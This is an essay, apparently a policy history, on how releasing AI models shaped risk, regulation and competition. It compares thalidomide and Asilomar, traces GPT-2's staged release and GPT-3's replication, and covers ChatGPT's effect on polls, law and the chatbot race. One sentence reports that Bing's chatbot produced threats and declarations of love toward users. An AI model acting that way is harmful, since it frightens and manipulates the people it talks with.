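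Senator Estes Kefauver was already campaigning to reform drug law. He had opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959, mainly about high prices, and introduced a bill in 1961. Opponents had badly weakened the bill by the early summer of 1962, but public anger revived it after the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's refusal in July. Congress unanimously passed a much stronger version, and President Kennedy signed it that October. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments left out Kefauver's proposals on prices, but they required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, ended automatic approval, and obliged researchers to obtain patients' consent in most trials.

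Some reform might have passed anyway, so the scandal most likely made the law stronger. The law's new requirement to prove effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug was an effective sedative. Most American families were protected by a stubborn official enforcing an older law, from 1938, that required evidence of safety. Congress had passed that law after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Reformers had already been working on a bill for years then too, and in both cases public alarm helped largely because someone had already drafted legislation.

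Animal tests before sale might have exposed the danger of thalidomide. In 1962, after the drug had caused birth defects in Europe, researchers produced similar defects in the offspring of rabbits. American lawmakers could learn from what had happened in Europe and write rules in response to a drug that their own country had never approved.

Under the rules, companies still have to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it in the United States. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had sharply reduced the number of new medicines and had cost patients more than they saved them. Competitors did not race to copy thalidomide after 1961, because its danger made it worthless as a treatment for morning sickness. But the ability that makes a powerful AI model dangerous may also be what rivals and customers want.

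### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that such bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a much easier technique that would soon let many more laboratories do such work.

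In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and other journals asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first was giving antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that lacked these traits. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that the danger was only potential. They asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

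As far as anyone knows, scientists in open research observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 researchers and other specialists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with journalists present. They agreed to resume most work, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk, but to postpone the most dangerous experiments. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

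In the same month the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard University's plan for a laboratory to do moderately risky work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci and other residents asked why scientists should decide what risks the city took. Scientists testified on both sides. After a second hearing in July, the council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend such experiments and appointed a board of residents, none of them specialists in the field, to study them. In early 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead with safeguards beyond those the NIH required, and the council made those safeguards law.

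Citizens could therefore learn about a technical danger, question experts and write rules without using a product or suffering an accident, but they needed scientists willing to speak publicly about their own work. The federal guidelines lasted for decades, though the NIH relaxed them greatly from 1978 as no evidence of danger appeared. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of research. It is unclear from the history whether the precautions worked or the original fears were exaggerated.

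The moratorium did not stop competition, and the rules affected competitors unequally. Laboratories that took federal money had to follow them, while private companies did so voluntarily. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, a new company, built the insulin genes chemically, which the guidelines treated much more leniently, and succeeded first. The agreement also did not prevent secret work. Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar, yet the Soviet Union was expanding a hidden biological weapons programme that came to use genetic engineering. There is little reason to think that the conference caused this expansion.

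### Where the analogies with AI fail

None of these cases closely matches the release of an AI model. The bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone what the weapon could do but gave nobody else access to it. It more closely resembles a company demonstrating what a model can do without releasing it. The spies, and to a lesser extent the Smyth Report, helped a rival catch up, as distillation or stolen weights might.

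AI models are also far easier to copy than atomic bombs. Even with a detailed description of the American bomb, the Soviet Union needed reactors, uranium mines and hundreds of thousands of workers. Someone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in hours, although running the model at scale still takes many chips. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the story of Fermi's carbon measurement to argue that American AI companies should guard their research secrets from China. The ease of copying strengthens his case for security. But keeping the carbon result secret helped the Americans because Germany had made a mistake and had no published figure to check it against. Several well-funded AI companies working on the same problem are less likely to share such a mistake for long.

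International inspection was easier to imagine for uranium than for software. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They wanted it to oversee only efforts above a certain level of capability and leave companies free to develop weaker models. The nuclear agency was founded in 1957, eleven years after Baruch presented his plan, and by then three countries had tested hydrogen bombs or were about to. If AI agreements took as long, they would come too late for many generations of models.

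People usually use the drug analogy to argue for caution. Mizrahi used it to argue for trials before sale, and *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their developers had shown them to be safe and effective. But the FDA controls sale, and an AI model, unlike a drug in storage, can do dangerous work inside the company before anyone buys it. A company can also stop selling a drug and recall the remaining pills, as Grünenthal did, but no developer can recall open weights.

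Asilomar has appealed mostly to people who want AI developers to slow down. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference on AI there in 2017, and in 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company announced such a pause in response. The biologists had been in a better position to stop. Most worked at universities, a delay cost them little money, and the agency that funded many of them could enforce the rules that followed. Frontier AI, by contrast, is already dominated by companies. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

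## GPT-2 and GPT-3: staged release and how quickly others caught up

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version, hoping to start the kind of early discussion that Berg recommended. AI researchers usually shared their models at the time. OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, and in 2020 it offered the much larger GPT-3 only through a paid interface. Both models are now outdated. GPT-2 could write about a page of coherent text if the user tried a few times, while current models can complete long software and research tasks with little help.

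### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. The model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. None of these harms is catastrophic in the sense used here, so GPT-2 is better evidence of how withholding a model works in practice than of whether it prevents a disaster.

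OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It expected some researchers to reproduce its results, but hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what developers should publish. The company called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted a staged release in May, when it published a second version of GPT-2 and began sharing the larger versions with selected researchers.

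| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

Researchers at Cornell University produced the credibility scores by asking people to rate text from different versions of GPT-2. The full model scored only slightly higher than the August version, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had chosen which GPT-2 articles the readers saw.

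The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could get GPT-2 to write propaganda by training it further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how well software could recognise its writing. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful.

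When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. This is only weak evidence that the model was harmless, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of the nine months, and misuse of text that is hard to detect leaves few traces. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

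### Students copied the model within months

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model the same size as GPT-2. He had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. The project took about 200 hours and cost him €600–800 in cloud services. A Google programme gave him the most expensive part, the computing power for training, for free. Leahy planned to publish the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he decided against it. His model turned out to be weaker than OpenAI's.

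Two master's students at Brown University did publish theirs that August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google again provided the computing power. The students had no experience with language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and used a text-encoding tool that OpenAI had released with its small models. They argued that withholding their copy would protect nobody because so many others could make one, and that researchers needed such models to build detectors.

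OpenAI's refusal therefore kept a model of this size from the general public for about six months. For roughly the last two months before the November release, almost anyone could use the Brown version instead. More capable groups had waited even less, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated GPT-2. In January 2026, according to Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a model of GPT-2's level for about $73, roughly 1/600 of the 2019 cost.

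OpenAI influenced what other developers released more than what they built. The Allen Institute, the AI company Hugging Face and the start-up AI21 Labs all held back their largest text generators that year. Meanwhile, Nvidia trained a GPT-2-style model more than five times the size of the original.

Staged release also depends on good security. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

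### GPT-3 behind a paid interface

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI never published the full model's weights. It kept them on its own computers and sold access through an interface for programmers (an API), admitting customers from a waiting list until November 2021.

Every API request passed through OpenAI's systems, so the company could look for abuse and cut off the customers responsible. The API also brought in money, which free downloads did not.

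This control weakened once people could run a comparable model themselves. In mid-2022 the BigScience research collaboration published BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier estimated that generating 150 million words cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's API and $240 in computing power with BLOOM. A skilled computer scientist needed up to three months to get BLOOM running, but nobody could then monitor how they used it.

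### How others caught up with GPT-3

Cottier's study is the most detailed account of how GPT-3's abilities spread. In 2022 Cottier spent about 500 hours examining nine language models, including GPT-3, using public sources and interviews or emails with around 30 experts. Cottier counted a model as a replication of GPT-3 only if it had the same design and scored within 2% on the same tests. Cottier warns that many of the estimates are very uncertain and that all the cases come from one narrow area of AI.

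Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It did not publish the model, Gopher, for another year. The first successful replication was OPT-175B, which Meta published in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 by Cottier's count. Meta let researchers download it on request.

Cottier found that the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was the cost of computing power, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. GPT-3's final training run cost an estimated $12 million. Meta spent only about $1.7 million on its equivalent, largely because it had more efficient chips. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy helped to found, tried but managed only a model about a ninth of the size. Withholding the weights kept GPT-3 from students and small groups for about two years, compared with six months for GPT-2,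 but did little to hold back a company as rich as Google.

Cottier also ranked the factors that made it easier or more likely for others to build such models. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do came first, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but they didn't know that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful, or that making language models larger improved them so predictably.

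Published methods mattered less, especially to the leading developers. Cottier estimated that disclosing all of a model's training settings saves anyone replicating the model about 8% of the computing cost. EleutherAI probably saved a month by using GPT-3's published settings, but lost about two months because no suitable training code was available. Meta, with more staff, lost about two weeks for the same reason.

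The ranking rests on judgement, and some of the progress would have happened anyway. A DeepMind researcher told Cottier that colleagues had begun building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, though GPT-3 gave the work a push. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and the benefits of scale, another developer would have made the same discoveries about six months later, with a 90% confidence range of 1 to 18 months. Publication may therefore have sped up the leading developers by months.

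It is harder to say how much customer access contributed to this. Rivals could learn a great deal from the paper alone. But public interest rose most sharply after early API users posted demonstrations on Twitter, so access added to the publicity even though nobody outside received the weights. A company that wants to keep its lead would have to hide its results as well as its model. OpenAI appears to have done this briefly, since Cottier estimated that it held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months. In 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but still announced it.

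### Who took notice

GPT-2 became known well beyond the field, largely because OpenAI had refused to release it. The company gave selected news outlets a demonstration version, and *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described wide media coverage marked by amazement and concern. Most language researchers were unimpressed, and many thought OpenAI was withholding the model to attract attention. Even Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute, which had copied OpenAI's cautious approach, questioned the fanfare in MIT Technology Review. From May, anyone could try the smaller versions on the website Talk to Transformer, so the public no longer had to rely on journalists' descriptions.

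In June 2019 OpenAI testified to Congress about the risks of synthetic media, including machine-written text. It had already urged governments to measure AI's abilities and track its effects on society more systematically.

It is difficult to trace any binding rule to GPT-2. In December 2020 the United States passed a law to support research on detecting synthetic media, but it was named after generative adversarial networks, a different technique known mainly for faking images and video, and concern about such fakes was older than GPT-2. The clearer results were voluntary. OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, began a project on when researchers should publish their work, and the partner institutions gained early access to a model they could study. This helped safety research, but there is no sign that it brought in new funding comparable to the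 millions that companies soon spent on copying GPT-3.

The academic paper *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended a more formal system, in which a neutral board decides who gets early access during a staged release. OpenAI had chosen its own examiners, who might fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

### The argument over what GPT-2 taught

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap but now expected continuous progress. It argued that in a "discontinuous world", developers can only practise for that leap by "treating the systems of today with outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2.

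Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, objected that this got the history wrong. In posts quoted in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that OpenAI had already practiced iterative deployment with GPT-2 by releasing the model incrementally and sharing what it learned at each step. He added that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution, and that this caution had not depended on expecting a sudden leap to AGI. He worried that OpenAI's new account would encourage the company to "just keep shipping".

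The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's announcement was about spam, impersonation and fake news, and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. But OpenAI has a point about practice, because it presented the decision partly as a rehearsal for later models, for which it expected safety concerns to grow. Brundage's description also fits the period from May onwards better than February, when OpenAI had not yet committed to releasing the larger versions.

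Mowshowitz also defended OpenAI's initial caution with GPT-2. Critics in 2019 had wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, when nobody knew what people would do with it. He thought the fears looked silly only in hindsight, and that iterative deployment is meant to test such fears while the developer can still turn the model off. This reasoning fits GPT-3's API better than GPT-2's release, in which OpenAI could only hold back the next version.

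Robert Trager, one of the researchers behind the race models, told Nolan he thought iterative deployment worked best when a company released models often and changed little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from their predecessors. GPT-3 was over 100 times the size of GPT-2, so OpenAI could learn only a limited amount about the larger model from a year in which the smaller one did no harm.

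Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 essay that people can be right about a danger and still badly misjudge when it will arrive (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He had become more wary of using imagined future risks to justify new government powers, because governments rarely give powers back. He still supported OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor the technology.

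## ChatGPT's effect on public opinion and law

GPT-2 and GPT-3 mainly interested specialists. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released for free on November 30, 2022, reached the general public. Its underlying model was only modestly better than models programmers could already use through OpenAI's paid API, but it had a new chat window that anyone could use. If releasing a model makes the public demand rules, the effect should be easiest to see with ChatGPT.

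*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) examined 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months. It calls the launch a "focusing event", meaning an event that concentrates public attention on a technology. It suggests that ChatGPT drew more discussion than OpenAI's image generator DALL-E because more jobs involve writing than making pictures, because machine-written text is harder to recognise, and because Microsoft built the technology into widely used products. The discussion became more critical over the two months, mostly because sceptics joined late, while the early enthusiasts kept their views. Programmers tended to join early and approve of ChatGPT, while people who write for a living tended to join later and like it less.

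### Opinion before and after the release

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has the best series of surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release. It asks how much people have heard about AI, and whether its increased use in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table combines figures from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* and *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025).

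| Share of US adults | 2021 | Dec. 2022 | Aug. 2023 | 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard or read "a lot" about AI | no figure | 26% | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

Each of the first three surveys had more than 10,000 respondents, and the one in 2025 had 5,023. The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and concern was only one point higher than the year before. Concern rose 14 points over the next eight months, when Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 also came out and leading scientists issued warnings. The surveys cannot separate the effects of these events.

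Greater awareness does not by itself explain the jump in concern. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. People who had heard a lot were less concerned both times. After 2023, awareness rose another 14 points, but concern hardly changed and was at 52% in June 2026.

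A Swiss survey has a cleaner baseline because its first round took place ten months before ChatGPT's release. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 others in the summer of 2023 answered the same questions about how acceptable it was to use AI in seven kinds of decision. The share of answers calling it "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. The share of Swiss news articles about AI tripled, and members of parliament raised the subject far more often.

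Most of this concern was not about catastrophe. Kennedy and colleagues asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason. The most common answer, given by 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and relationships. Only 17% of the group, or about 10% of all adults, mentioned difficulty controlling AI, and some of them meant that regulation was slow. TechNewsWorld reported another Pew survey in which 63% of those who had heard of ChatGPT thought chatbots would have little or no effect on their own jobs.

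### Fear of catastrophe

Few pollsters had asked about human extinction before 2022. A Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated a question from April 2015 about whether intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In 2015, 44% of 1,005 Americans were very or somewhat worried. In late January 2023, 55% of 805 were, and 60% had heard of products such as ChatGPT. The whole rise cannot be attributed to ChatGPT, because a lot else happened in AI during those eight years. People who had followed AI news closely were also about as worried as those who had not. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good barely changed, from 42% in 2015 to 41% in 2023.

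The polling company YouGov began asking Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race only after ChatGPT's release. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. Critics complained that earlier questions in the poll had frightened people, so YouGov asked 1,000 others with those questions moved or removed, and again got 46%. The share was 43% among 1,989 people in a November poll by YouGov (2023). MarketingProfs reported that it had dropped to 36% by the end of 2024, and YouGov then measured 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. Wording matters a good deal. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* reports a 2023 poll in which 61% agreed with a looser statement about a threat to humanity's future.

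In YouGov's second April poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never did. This gap may partly reflect age, because young people use AI more and adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to be concerned. It therefore doesn't show by itself that using a model teaches people about its dangers. Regular users also tend to like AI. By June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected it to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad.

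The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, which began before ChatGPT's release, is mainly about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings or experiences. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared responses from 1,232 Americans in late 2021 with responses from 1,169 in spring 2023. Only nine of 93 measures changed significantly, but one was how threatened people felt by AI. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% among 1,099 people in late 2024. The 2021 survey had no questions about extinction, so the data cannot show whether fear of extinction grew.

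Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) compared two samples of nearly 500 people, from March 2021 and April 2023. More people in the second believed that AI could match humans at any intellectual task, but opinion on building such a system stayed weakly favourable and did not change significantly. The researchers had to switch to the survey platform Prolific for the second sample. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found that people on Prolific see less risk in AI than a representative sample does, so the switch may have hidden a rise in opposition.

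The surveys are strong evidence that awareness grew and that everyday concern rose sharply in 2023, but they do not show that ChatGPT caused a lasting rise in fear of catastrophe.

### Warnings from scientists and a Senate hearing

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot on February 7, 2023, and within days it was producing threats and declarations of love. On March 14, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much stronger than the model behind the original ChatGPT. Neither release depended on ChatGPT's success, because OpenAI already had GPT-4 in-house and Microsoft was already working on a chatbot for Bing before ChatGPT came out.

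The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 appeared eight days after GPT-4's release, so it is easier to attribute to GPT-4 than to ChatGPT. YouGov found that 57% of Americans supported a pause when the question included no arguments, and 60% when it included arguments on both sides.

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two of the best-known signatories, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had recently changed their minds about the danger. Bengio has said that ChatGPT made him take it seriously. Hinton, who left Google that month to speak freely, cited GPT-4 but also a Google model that could explain jokes, which the company had described in a paper but not released.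 Public release was one way for such people to become alarmed, but insiders and close readers of research papers could also learn what unreleased models could do.

The US Senate hearing on May 16 has the most direct link to ChatGPT. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened it by playing an AI-generated imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman, the main witness, proposed an agency to license the most powerful models. Congress held more meetings on AI that year, but by the end of 2025 it had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models.

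### The US executive order, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes

In October 2022, before ChatGPT, the White House published non-binding principles for AI that dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and faulty automated decisions. After ChatGPT, it paid much more attention to frontier models. In May 2023 it called in the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and in July seven companies promised to test their models for dangers before releasing them. President Biden's executive order of October 30 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had also added to the president's worries.

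Britain changed its approach to AI within a few months. In March 2023 its government planned to leave AI to existing regulators and said very little about catastrophe. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, citing ChatGPT as an example. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, then announced an international summit in June. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain turned its taskforce into the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the United States announced its own the same week.

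Given the timing, ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably contributed to all of this, but voters had little to do with it. Scientists and company executives talked to officials who had just seen what the technology could do.

### Rules in China and the European Union

China's rules on "deep synthesis", which covered computer-generated text as well as fake images and voices, are dated November 25, 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. Its draft rules of April 2023 were specifically about generative AI and followed a rush by Chinese companies to build their own chatbots. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so China was reacting to a product sold elsewhere, like the American lawmakers who learned from thalidomide in Europe. The final rules, which took effect in August, were softer than the draft. They dealt largely with what chatbots could say and covered only services offered to the public. *Last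 Week with ChatGPT (2023)*, a study of the Chinese social network Weibo, found that posts became less neutral and used the word "safe" more often after GPT-4's release, which is weak evidence that GPT-4 also influenced opinion there.

The EU's AI Act, proposed in April 2021, originally sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. By December 6, 2022, member states had added some requirements for general-purpose AI but left the details for later. They had negotiated that text almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament went further than the member states. In April 2023, its leading negotiators responded to the pause letter by promising rules designed for general-purpose models, and the Parliament included those rules in the position it adopted in June.

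That November, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace the binding duties with a voluntary code. The final Act requires developers to document all general-purpose models, and also to assess risks and report incidents for the most powerful ones. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this second group. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The EU would have had an AI Act without ChatGPT, but its rules for frontier models would probably have been weaker and vaguer.

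### What survived until the end of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement. Both governments kept their safety institutes but renamed them. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Republicans in Congress then tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July, after objections from state officials, child-safety campaigners and musicians. By then, concern about AI was no longer partisan. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Another attempt failed late in the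 year, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

California's legislature passed a strict safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December after weakening it, has similar requirements and takes effect in 2027. Neither law limits how capable a model can be. Their connection to ChatGPT is indirect, since they were signed about three years after its release and legislators had many later models to consider.

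### Whether public attention changes policy

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on issues the public ignores and lose influence when it starts paying attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It distinguishes what people think about an issue from its salience, meaning how important they consider it compared with other problems. Most people favour regulating AI, but in June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment.

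Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. They rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, warnings about jobs and children worked best and warnings about extinction worked worst in every demographic group. The researchers want to mobilise the public, so they are not neutral, and search data are a crude measure of political pressure. Still, their findings fit the Senate vote, in which children and musicians' livelihoods were more prominent than extinction.

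This complicates the argument that release lowers catastrophic risk. The public did not demand the measures of 2023 in any organised way, so officials could later drop some of them without losing much political support. The suicide cases did raise interest in regulation, and people learned of those cases because the products were public. But rules that protect teenagers from a chatbot do little to stop a company from losing control of a more capable system. Public concern about everyday harms reduces catastrophic risk only if someone uses it to pass broader rules, as Kefauver did with drug law.

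### The objection that early alarm wastes credibility

In 2023, some people who feared an AI catastrophe worried that their warnings were being taken seriously too soon. If dangerous AI was still decades away, the public would hear about extinction for years while chatbots did nothing worse than spread errors and help students cheat. Politicians who had spoken up would look foolish, and nobody would listen by the time the danger was real. Releasing a model could make this worse if people use it and see nothing terrible happen.

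The better reply is that waiting is risky too, because governments need years to hire experts and write laws. The safety institutes could not have tested the models of 2025 if nobody had set them up in 2023. A weaker reply is that AI would keep improving and surprising people, so few would conclude that the warnings had been silly. Impressive and useful products might equally persuade people that the technology is safe.

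Opinion data give the objection only limited support. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, but most of the drop had reversed by June 2025. Kennedy and colleagues found that 36% of Americans thought people had made AI a smaller deal than it really is, while only 21% thought they had made it a bigger one. Concern fell more clearly among politicians. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. But Vance's main concern was American competitiveness, so failed predictions may have had little to do with his position.

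### How much would have happened anyway

Without ChatGPT, the public would still have had access to a powerful chatbot within months. Microsoft released Bing's chatbot ten weeks after ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks after that. Public attention might have grown more slowly, because OpenAI itself initially offered GPT-4 only to paying subscribers and selected programmers. A delay of several months would probably not have prevented the American executive order or the AI safety institutes. It could have mattered more for the EU's AI Act, because the European Parliament settled its position in June 2023 and public attention might have come too late to affect the negotiations.

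Hinton's case suggests that if every company had kept its chatbots private for years, some scientists would still have raised the alarm, as Szilard and Berg did. But they would have had much more trouble convincing a senator or prime minister who could not try the technology. The public release of frontier models therefore probably deserves substantial credit for the rules of 2023 to 2025, though ChatGPT's particular release date deserves much less. The same publicity also drew money into building stronger models, which counts against that credit. By the end of 2025, the new rules had made companies disclose more about their models but had not stopped any company from training one.

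## ChatGPT's effect on competition and on money for safety

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google already had a chatbot. It had announced the underlying model, LaMDA, in 2021 but let few outsiders use it. Three weeks after ChatGPT came out, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". According to Neuron Makers, which retells that report, chief executive Sundar Pichai reassigned teams across the company. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned to review Google's AI plans after years away from daily business.

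### The rush to release chatbots

Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft launched Bing's, and opened it to the public in March. An early advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that one employee who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that Google's head of AI governance had overruled reviewers who thought it was not ready. She replied that senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch. Bard's mistakes endangered few people, but Google had held LaMDA back partly because it feared such mistakes. Its decision to launch Bard is therefore good evidence that one company's release can make another accept risks it had previously refused.

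Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* lists this investment among the effects of ChatGPT, but the two companies were already negotiating in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT may have increased the sum or sped up the deal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Microsoft's rival Google.

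Chinese companies joined in as well. By early February, Baidu was preparing a similar chatbot for March (Roose, 2023, *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*). Later that year, Elon Musk launched xAI, former Google and Meta researchers started Mistral AI in France, and a Chinese hedge fund set up DeepSeek. Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how people might misuse them.

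### The Claude that Anthropic held back

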